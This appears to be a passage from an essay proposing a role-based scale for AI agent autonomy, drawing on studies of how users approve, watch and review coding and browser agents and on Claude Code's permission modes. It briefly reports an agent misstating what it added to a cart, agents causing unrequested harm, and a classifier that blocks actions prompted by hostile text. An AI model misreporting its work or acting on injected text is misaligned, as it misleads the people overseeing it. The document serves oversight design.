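| Browser agents | 4 to 5 |
| Enterprise platforms while a customer designs an agent | 1 to 2 |
| Enterprise platforms once the agent is running | 3 to 5 |

A single enterprise product, such as HubSpot's Breeze, can span most of the scale. An employee sets up an agent by filling in a template and makes the decisions herself. A change in a database can then start the agent, which may finish the job with nobody involved. Staufer and colleagues put Breeze at Levels 1 to 3 during design and at Level 5 when it runs on automatic triggers, though the underlying model can be the same in both phases.

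If HubSpot gave Breeze a single rating of Level 3, the rating would describe the user as a consultant, but the agent never consults the user while it is running. Consumer products have the same problem. Staufer and colleagues rate an ordinary chat at Level 1 and "deep research" in the same product at Levels 3 to 5, and they warn that users may not anticipate when a request will lead to consequential actions. SAE International rates features rather than cars for much the same reason. A running agent can also have several modes, because the customer can often choose which actions need approval. An agent that changes customer records on its own needs a different rating from one that waits for an employee's approval.

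The evidence for the split between design and deployment is weaker than the table suggests. Staufer and colleagues found AI help with the design work on 8 of the 13 enterprise platforms, and they name only six products whose agents often run without human involvement. They also worked from public documents and did not test how the agents behaved, so they could easily have missed a safeguard that a developer had not published. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries in the Index, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

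Documents also cannot show whether people use a product as its developer expects. In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval before each action by default, but many users had turned off these requests.

### Approving actions beforehand

In the usage logs that Anthropic published in February 2026, people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. People with 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

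Anthropic attributes the increase to growing trust, but notes that some users may have wanted more independence from the start and taken time to change the setting. Self-selection could also contribute, since people who found the agent unreliable may have quit long before their 750th session. The logs cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day. A later Anthropic study of about 235,000 people reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Findings about such heavy users may not apply to an office worker who tries an agent once a month.

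Because the developer offers automatic approval as a setting, a user who turns it on has switched to a different agent mode, in which approving each action is no longer her job. A user who keeps the approval prompts but clicks "yes" without reading them still has that job and is neglecting it.

Some of the people who kept the prompts probably did click without reading. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them. A plan is easier to have an opinion about than a single command in the middle of a long job, which may mean little to the user.

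Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see whether people would notice a command they should refuse. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and did not know which part of their behavior the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

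Anthropic ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or just under 90 percent. On these figures, having a person review every command adds almost nothing to a good automated check.

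The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and nothing they approved could hurt them. Anthropic was also promoting the feature that won the comparison. The 89 percent would be more informative with a false-alarm rate, because a check that blocked every command would score 100 percent. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that real users could do several times better and still approve most dangerous commands.

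Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps to suit the work.

In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The user's usual job changed from approving each action to handling the actions that an automated check blocks. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to business-critical systems. So a user has to know which mode she is in and how much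 damage her current task could do.

### Watching and interrupting

Users who no longer approve each action may watch the agent instead, and Anthropic found some evidence of this. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 percent of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9 percent. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stopping it when they need to.

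The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the same figures and stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase may also have other causes. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely anyone watched. The reasons for interrupting vary, too:

| Why people interrupted Claude Code | Share of interruptions |
| --- | --- |
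| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They had changed their minds about the requirements | 5% |

Only the first of these, and perhaps part of the second, resembles a driver correcting a Level 2 feature. Another Claude model produced the categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying conversations by hand.

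A short turn is easy to watch, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns, those in the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that their length depended on what users were willing to delegate as well as on what Claude could do. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Intervening less may have been reasonable if there was less to correct.

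Few people seem to want to watch an agent for 45 minutes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 employees of a large technology company try a web-browsing agent. Eight wanted to leave it running, do something else and come back to review the result. According to Staufer and colleagues, users of Comet and of Browser Use's agent cannot easily step in once the agent has started. Only 5 of the 30 agents in the Index offer a "watch mode" or similar feature for critical actions.

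### Answering the agent's questions

A user who does something else while an agent works depends on it to ask when it needs her input. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and that the difference grew as tasks became more complex. Claude Code asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

Most of these stops were a normal part of the work. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of them, asked about a vague or incomplete request in 13 percent, requested a password or other access in 12 percent, and requested approval or confirmation in 11 percent. In a car, the equivalent would be asking a passenger to choose between two routes, not issuing a request to intervene. A developer who counted all such questions as oversight could make users look more involved in safety than they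 are.

The logs don't show whether Claude asked at the right moments, whether users gave good answers, or how long they took to reply. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary. Reply time matters less than it does on a highway, because most coding agents can wait. The greater weakness is that an agent cannot ask about a mistake it has not detected, as in the database example.

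### Finding mistakes in finished work

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find such mistakes by themselves. The 36 participants, who all knew at least basic Python, each used a coding agent to do six short programming tasks. In a third of the tasks, the researchers had the agent produce correct code. In another third, the code had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the rest it had a defect that the checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that code could pass the checks and still be wrong.

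Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, or 39 percent. One of these defects was in a program that added up a customer's charges. The agent had written code that ignored refunds, when it should have subtracted them. Running the supplied example again would not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. Most participants tried to check the code in some way, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

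| What the participant did | Number of the 71 tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Made at least one check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest loss came between the first two rows, where participants had made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five cases the participant had the evidence on her screen but did not see what it meant, much like the drivers who were looking at the garbage bag when they hit it.

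Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of the extra five minutes must have gone into the repair, so it doesn't follow that five more minutes of checking would have helped the others. Programming knowledge also seems to have mattered. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

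Participants were poor judges of their own success. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. This is a problem for any arrangement that relies on users to decide when to look more closely.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with an obvious defect, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result needs repeating. The success rate also varied from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the 39 percent figure is not an estimate of how many mistakes programmers catch at work.

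People checking browser agents had similar trouble. In the first of three small studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 participants each ran three tasks at once. The person and the agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect tuna recipes from a website, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The agent recorded every step, but participants found the record long and repetitive. One participant accepted the agent's statement that it had added three items to the cart when the browser showed only two.

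Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a display showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it than with the original display, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. A developer who measured only speed and satisfaction would have considered the new display a clear success.

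### Code review under a mandate to double output

In these experiments, each person had only a few pieces of work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied review at a software company where the amount of work tripled. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before someone merges it. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

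The company reached its target in the tenth month. Its total number of pull requests was by then 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025, but it had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each handled about twice as many. Review changed in the meantime:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review in which a person wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
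| Approval by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. As their workload grew, reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of detailed review, and they mostly approved the additional pull requests without comment. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading that found no problems, but the records don't show which ones.

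The company had also deliberately changed some people's roles. Late in the period, it began to send pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so for some changes no person was supposed to check the code. This differs from a reviewer barely looking at code they are supposed to check, but both reduce human attention per change, and a manager who saw only the number of merged pull requests would have noticed neither.

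The code did not clearly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed low and declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. If human reviews had been catching many serious bugs, their absence would probably have shown up in these measures. But the measures would miss an undiscovered security flaw, or working code that nobody at the company understood. The study by He and colleagues also covered only one company, which was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on how much its developers could spend on the tools.

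Public code offers a check on these company records. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines open-source projects for AI research on GitHub, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter since early 2024. Pull requests with traceable AI involvement were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors more equally, so a few very productive people may account for most of it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code over time, whether or not the code showed signs of AI. By the end of the period, 17 percent of the pull requests had traceable AI involvement, but developers don't always disclose their use of AI, so some of the other code was probably AI-written too.

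## An agent scale based on roles

The users in these studies had jobs that included approving, watching, answering and reviewing. A scale built on J3016's principle would specify which of these jobs each user has. The scale below is an illustration. No developer or standards body has adopted it, and nobody has tested whether users understand it.

It starts with four questions about an agent mode:

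1. Who carries out the steps on a sustained basis?
2. Who checks the steps and corrects them?
3. Who must act when the agent fails or leaves its permitted conditions?
4. Are those conditions limited?

As with J3016, the answers come from the mode's design and the instructions to the user, not from a test. In the table, "system" means the agent and the software that runs it, including any automated reviewer.

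| Class | Carries out the steps | Checks and corrects | Acts after a failure | Closest SAE levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advised | Person | Person | Person | 0 |
| Supervised | System | Person | Person | 1 and 2 |
| On call | System | System | Person | 3 |
| Unattended | System | System | System | 4 and 5 |

The agent scale reduces SAE's six levels to four classes. It merges Levels 1 and 2 because the difference between them depends on steering and speed, which have no counterpart in office work, and because the person supervises at both levels. It merges Levels 4 and 5 because the step between them doesn't change anyone's job. The fourth question therefore doesn't create a separate class, and its answer goes next to the class name, as in "Unattended, for running the tests in one folder". The classes have names rather than numbers because so many people took SAE's numbers for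 a ranking.

### Approval before each action

Many agents ask for approval before they act, and J3016 has no level for this. A car cannot stop and wait for an answer before every turn of the wheel. It can wait for approval of a lane change, but the driver is supervising everything else in the meantime, so the feature is Level 2 whether or not it requires approval.

An agent can wait for a person's approval before every step. It would be Supervised under the four questions, because the system carries out the steps and a person checks them. But the same class also covers an agent that acts while a person watches, so it doesn't tell a user whether she can leave her desk. Suppose two people each ask an agent to delete duplicates from a folder of 400 invoices. One approves every deletion, and the other watches the deletions run. If both go to lunch, the first agent will still be waiting for an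 answer about the same invoice when its user returns, while the second may have emptied the folder.

The approver's role also differs from being on call, although both involve waiting for a signal. Someone on call may assume that the system has checked the steps between requests, but when an approver gets a request, nobody else has checked that step.

Published scales don't make clear where she belongs. Feng and colleagues' Level 1 includes an agent that suggests actions and waits for approval, but they call the Level 4 user an "approver".

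The best solution is probably to add a fifth class, Approved, and to expand the second question to cover both who checks the steps and whether the check comes before they take effect. This departs from J3016, whose questions are based on the assumption that the work cannot wait for a check.

In some modes, an agent asks before certain actions but not others. It might ask before it pays for groceries but rely on the user to notice wrong items in the basket. A mixed mode like this should take the class whose duty needs the most unprompted attention, because users are most likely to miss that duty. The grocery agent is therefore Supervised, since the user has to check the basket without being prompted.

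### What each party has to do

| Class | The person must | The system must |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advised | Carry out every step and judge the advice | Change nothing |
| Approved | Understand each action before allowing it | Describe the action accurately, and do nothing until she answers |
| Supervised | Follow the work without prompting, correct mistakes, and judge when the mode is suitable | Show its steps in time for her to correct them, and stop when she says so |
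| On call | Answer requests, and respond to evident failures such as a progress bar that has not moved for an hour | Check its own steps, stay within its conditions, ask for help in time, and keep the work safe while it waits |
| Unattended | Check the setup before starting, and then nothing | Check its own steps, stay within its conditions, and reach a safe stopping point without help |

A safe stopping point, the counterpart of a minimal risk condition, is a state in which the work can be left unattended for a while without further harm.

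How quickly a system must stop also differs between classes. According to SAE International, a Level 2 feature disengages immediately when the driver asks it to, but a Level 4 system may delay. The same distinction makes sense for agents. A supervised agent should stop immediately, because a supervisor who presses "stop" has seen something wrong and may have no other way to correct it. An unattended agent halfway through moving the online shop's customer records might do less damage if it switches back to the old database before stopping.

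People may review finished work in any class, and this review is separate from the jobs that define the class. For example, a new program waiting for a colleague to read it has not affected anyone yet. But changes to live customer records take effect while the agent is still working, so checking them is one of the jobs that define the class.

### Four modes of one coding agent

Anthropic's *permission modes* is the current documentation for the settings that control what its coding agent, Claude Code, may do without asking. An older copy, *Choose a permission mode*, also has a table of what each mode is for. Neither assigns roles to users, so the classes here are inferences from what the modes do and what Anthropic tells people to use them for.

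| Mode | What runs without asking | Who checks | Class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Mainly reading files | The user, before most edits, commands and network access | Approved |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the working folder | The user, afterwards for edits and beforehand for most other commands | Supervised |
| Auto | Nearly everything | A second AI model, the classifier | On call, except for sensitive work |
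| Don't ask | Reading, and whatever the user has approved in advance | Nobody while it runs | Unattended, if the approved list is safe |

Accept edits is a mixed mode. Anthropic recommends it for "iterating on code you're reviewing", and the user can compare the old and new versions of a file at any time. Because nothing prompts her to look at the edits, her duty to do so is more demanding than a duty to respond to prompts, and the mode is therefore Supervised.

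Auto mode is harder to place on the scale. A classifier reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the user's request, affect unfamiliar infrastructure, or seem to be prompted by hostile text Claude read. The user can do something else until repeated blocks cause Claude Code to start asking for approval again. By default, the classifier also blocks changes to live databases, so the shop's migration would be outside the mode's usual conditions.

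But the classifier checks for dangerous actions, not faulty programs, so a strict reader could call the whole mode Supervised. On call seems to fit better when somebody will review the program before anyone uses it, because nobody expects the user to follow the work as it happens. On call doesn't fit sensitive operations, for which Anthropic says auto mode is no replacement for review. There the user has to check the actions herself and would do better in Manual.

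The class of "don't ask" depends partly on the user, who lists what Claude may do, whereas a carmaker sets the limits of its own feature. In Anthropic's example, Claude may read files and run a project's tests, and Claude Code refuses anything else that would need approval. If such a run stops halfway, it should leave nothing dangerous behind. But if the user also allows a command that publishes the program to customers, a run that stops halfway could leave them with a broken product, and the label "Unattended" would be wrong.

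The limits also have to be firm. If a user in auto mode types "don't push", the classifier will block Claude from uploading its changes. Anthropic warns that this instruction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

A user can change class without noticing. Because auto mode is now the default, a new user may be on call without having chosen to be. If she first asks Claude for a plan, one of the buttons for approving it also starts auto mode. The status bar then reads "auto mode on". A label such as "on call: answer when asked" would describe her role more clearly.

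OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a setting that corresponds closely to the second question. OpenAI separates what Codex can technically reach from when it must ask for approval. When Codex asks to go beyond its usual boundary, the request goes to the user by default, but she can choose to send eligible requests to a reviewer agent instead. The job of judging those requests can therefore move from a person to the system without changing the agent or its boundary.

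### A stronger model in the same mode

Suppose a programmer uses accept edits mode, and her company replaces the model with one that makes half as many mistakes. The new model still edits her files without asking. She is still supposed to review the edits, and most other commands still need her approval. The answers to all four questions are the same, so the mode is still Supervised.

Anthropic explains that Claude Code, not the model, enforces the permission rules, so a better model may propose better commands but can't run more of them without permission. The same mode has also been offered with different models. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode with both Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6.

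The stronger model might be a good reason for Anthropic to stop expecting users of accept edits mode to review the edits, but the programmer's job would change only when Anthropic told her she no longer had to review them.

As in J3016, each role requires a minimum level of capability, so a weaker model can make a class unavailable. Anthropic does not support auto mode on older models such as Opus 4.5, and a session that cannot use auto mode starts in Manual. A user who switches to such a model goes from being on call to approving actions.

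### A capable agent and a simple script

The shop also has a script that runs at two o'clock every night. It copies the orders to a second disk, compares the copy with the original, and deletes the previous night's copy only if the two match. If the disk is full, the script removes the partial copy and stops. The script is about ten lines long and uses no AI model.

The script is Unattended because nobody has to watch it and it reaches a safe stopping point by itself. The programmer's agent is Supervised, even though it could have written the script in a minute. The script isn't strictly an AI agent, but none of the four questions is about intelligence.

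SAE International makes the same comparison with vehicles. Driverless people movers, which have run on enclosed courses at airports for decades, count as Level 4. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather has to be far more capable.

The comparison is less strange when the labels are given in full. The script is "Unattended, for copying one set of orders to one disk", and the agent is "Supervised, for any programming work in this folder". A manager who saw only the first word of each might think the script was the more advanced product.

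### A block on one dangerous command

Claude Code has a check for commands that would delete everything on the computer or a critical folder, such as the user's home folder. The check applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks, though the user can switch it off in that mode. In Manual mode, the user must approve such a command even if it is on a pre-approved list.

This check could save someone's work, but it gets no class, for the same reason that emergency braking gets no SAE level. It acts only when a particular kind of command comes up, does none of the work, and leaves all the other checking to whoever was already responsible for it. A user in accept edits mode must review the same edits with or without it.

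She would also be unwise to rely on it. Anthropic warns that the check can miss some deletions and that it covers only two commands, while other commands can delete the same folders.

The classifier in auto mode also blocks commands, but it counts toward the class because it takes over a job that the user has in Manual. It reviews one action after another for the whole session, whether or not any of them is dangerous. One way to tell the two kinds of block apart is to imagine removing each one. Somebody else would have to review the actions if the classifier were gone, but removing the deletion check would change nobody's job and only reduce protection against one mistake.

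### Actions that finish before anyone can respond

In accept edits mode, Claude can delete a file in the working folder without asking. The user's role is to correct mistakes, but a mistaken deletion can't be corrected if she has no other copy, and it happens before she has read the command.

A Supervised mode should therefore let the agent act without approval only if the user can stop the action in time or undo it afterwards. Zheng and colleagues set a similar condition for supervised agents. In their examples, people can go back to an earlier version after a coding agent records a change in a project's history, but they can't reverse the commands an agent sends to an industrial chemical process.

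Developers can sometimes make an irreversible action reversible by delaying it. For example, an agent that emails 3,000 customers cannot recall the messages once they are sent, but it could hold them in the outbox for ten minutes. A supervisor who checks them would then have time to catch a mistake, such as a wrong discount code. If a delay is impossible, the developer can require approval for that action.

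Being on call doesn't help with irreversible actions, because a request for help comes too late once the emails are sent, so the system has to check beforehand. In auto mode, the classifier blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. When a command would discard any unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code first looks for such changes and reports what it finds to the classifier. These checks happen before the action, as they need to, but that doesn't show how often the classifier is right.

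### An absent user

An agent in an Approved mode waits if its user goes home, and the only harm is a night's delay. In the on-call class, a user who leaves an interactive session without telling anyone is still on call and is neglecting her job, like the Level 3 user who falls asleep.

A good design makes the user's absence less dangerous. In auto mode, if Claude tries to delete a critical folder, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown. According to Anthropic, if the user doesn't answer, Claude Code refuses the deletion and gives Claude instructions for what to do instead. After three unanswered prompts, it refuses such deletions immediately, without showing a prompt. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who reads slowly can still decide.

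Some runs have no user present by design. A company can start Claude Code from another program, with no screen for asking anyone a question. In auto mode, repeated blocks normally bring back the prompts, but in such a run the blocked action doesn't happen and Claude continues with the rest. Because nobody is on call, the run is Unattended, even though the mode is still called auto. The class therefore depends on how a customer runs the mode, and the same product can need two labels for one setting.

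Refusing an action isn't always enough to make an unattended run safe. Suppose an agent has to rename a column in a test database and then update the program that reads it. If the classifier allows the first command and blocks the second, the program stops working. Besides being able to refuse commands, an Unattended system would have to notice this and restore the old name, or stop before making the first change.

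### One person and many agents

The classes describe one person and one agent, but a programmer may have a dozen agents running. In an Approved mode, the agents would queue for her approval, which is slow but safe as long as she reads what she approves. In a Supervised mode, if each of the twelve took a step every 20 seconds, she would have to follow 36 steps a minute. Each agent's label would be reasonable by itself, but nobody could supervise all twelve at once.

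An on-call person can more easily serve several agents, up to a point. Suppose each agent works for an hour before it needs help, and each request takes her six minutes. Five agents would take up at most half of her time. With twenty agents, she could still answer only ten requests an hour, so each agent would get an answer about every two hours and stand idle for half of that time. If the agents are drafting code, the wait only delays the work, but if one of them has left a database half moved, the wait could do harm.

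A label could therefore include how many agents one person may oversee, for example "On call, up to five per person". The number would come from tests of how often the agents send requests and how long people take to answer them.

Some products reduce the number by having one agent manage the others. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the task Claude gives a helper agent, then each of the helper's actions, then its report. If the report looks suspicious, the main agent still receives it, with a warning attached. The user can be on call for the whole group because the system does this checking. In a Supervised mode, she would be responsible for the helpers' mistakes too, including those of helpers she didn't know Claude had started.

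### Pairing the class with evidence

A serious objection to role-based labels is that they can assign a duty nobody can perform. In manual mode, the user is responsible for refusing dangerous commands, but most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved the one planted in their session. The label "Approved" correctly describes the testers' job but doesn't show how badly most of them did it.

Users, like drivers, need to know their job in advance, so the class should not change to match the results. Evidence about whether each party can do its part should instead appear next to the class.

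Unlike the capability rating that Zheng and colleagues pair with permission, this evidence should concern a particular job and cover the person as well as the agent:

| Class | What the evidence should show | A possible test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advised | People recognize bad advice | Mix wrong suggestions with good ones |
| Approved | People refuse harmful actions | Plant dangerous commands, late in long sessions as well as early |
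| Supervised | People notice mistakes in time and can undo them | Plant mistakes that trigger no alert, and time the corrections |
| On call | The system asks when it should, and people answer in time | Cause failures, then count the missed requests and time the slowest answers |
| Unattended | The system reaches a safe stopping point | Interrupt runs at random moments and inspect what is left |

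Anthropic's experiment provides some of these numbers. If an agent proposed ten dangerous commands in a year, then at the experiment's rates a user in Manual mode would let about nine of them run, and the classifier would let through about one. If those rates held in real use, they would be a strong reason to prefer auto mode.

The scale cannot set the standard of evidence. One missed command a year may be acceptable on a spare laptop but not in a hospital. When the evidence is clearly too weak for the work, the developer should redesign the mode or withdraw it, because warning users to be more careful would still leave them with a job they cannot do.

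Evidence also goes out of date sooner than a class does. Suppose a supervised agent makes ten serious mistakes a month and its user catches nine. The company installs a model that makes only five. The user sees fewer mistakes, begins to trust the agent, and now catches 70 percent of them instead of 90. On average, she misses 1.5 mistakes a month, up from one. The agent is better and its class is still Supervised, but the company would discover that results had worsened only by testing the user and the agent together again.
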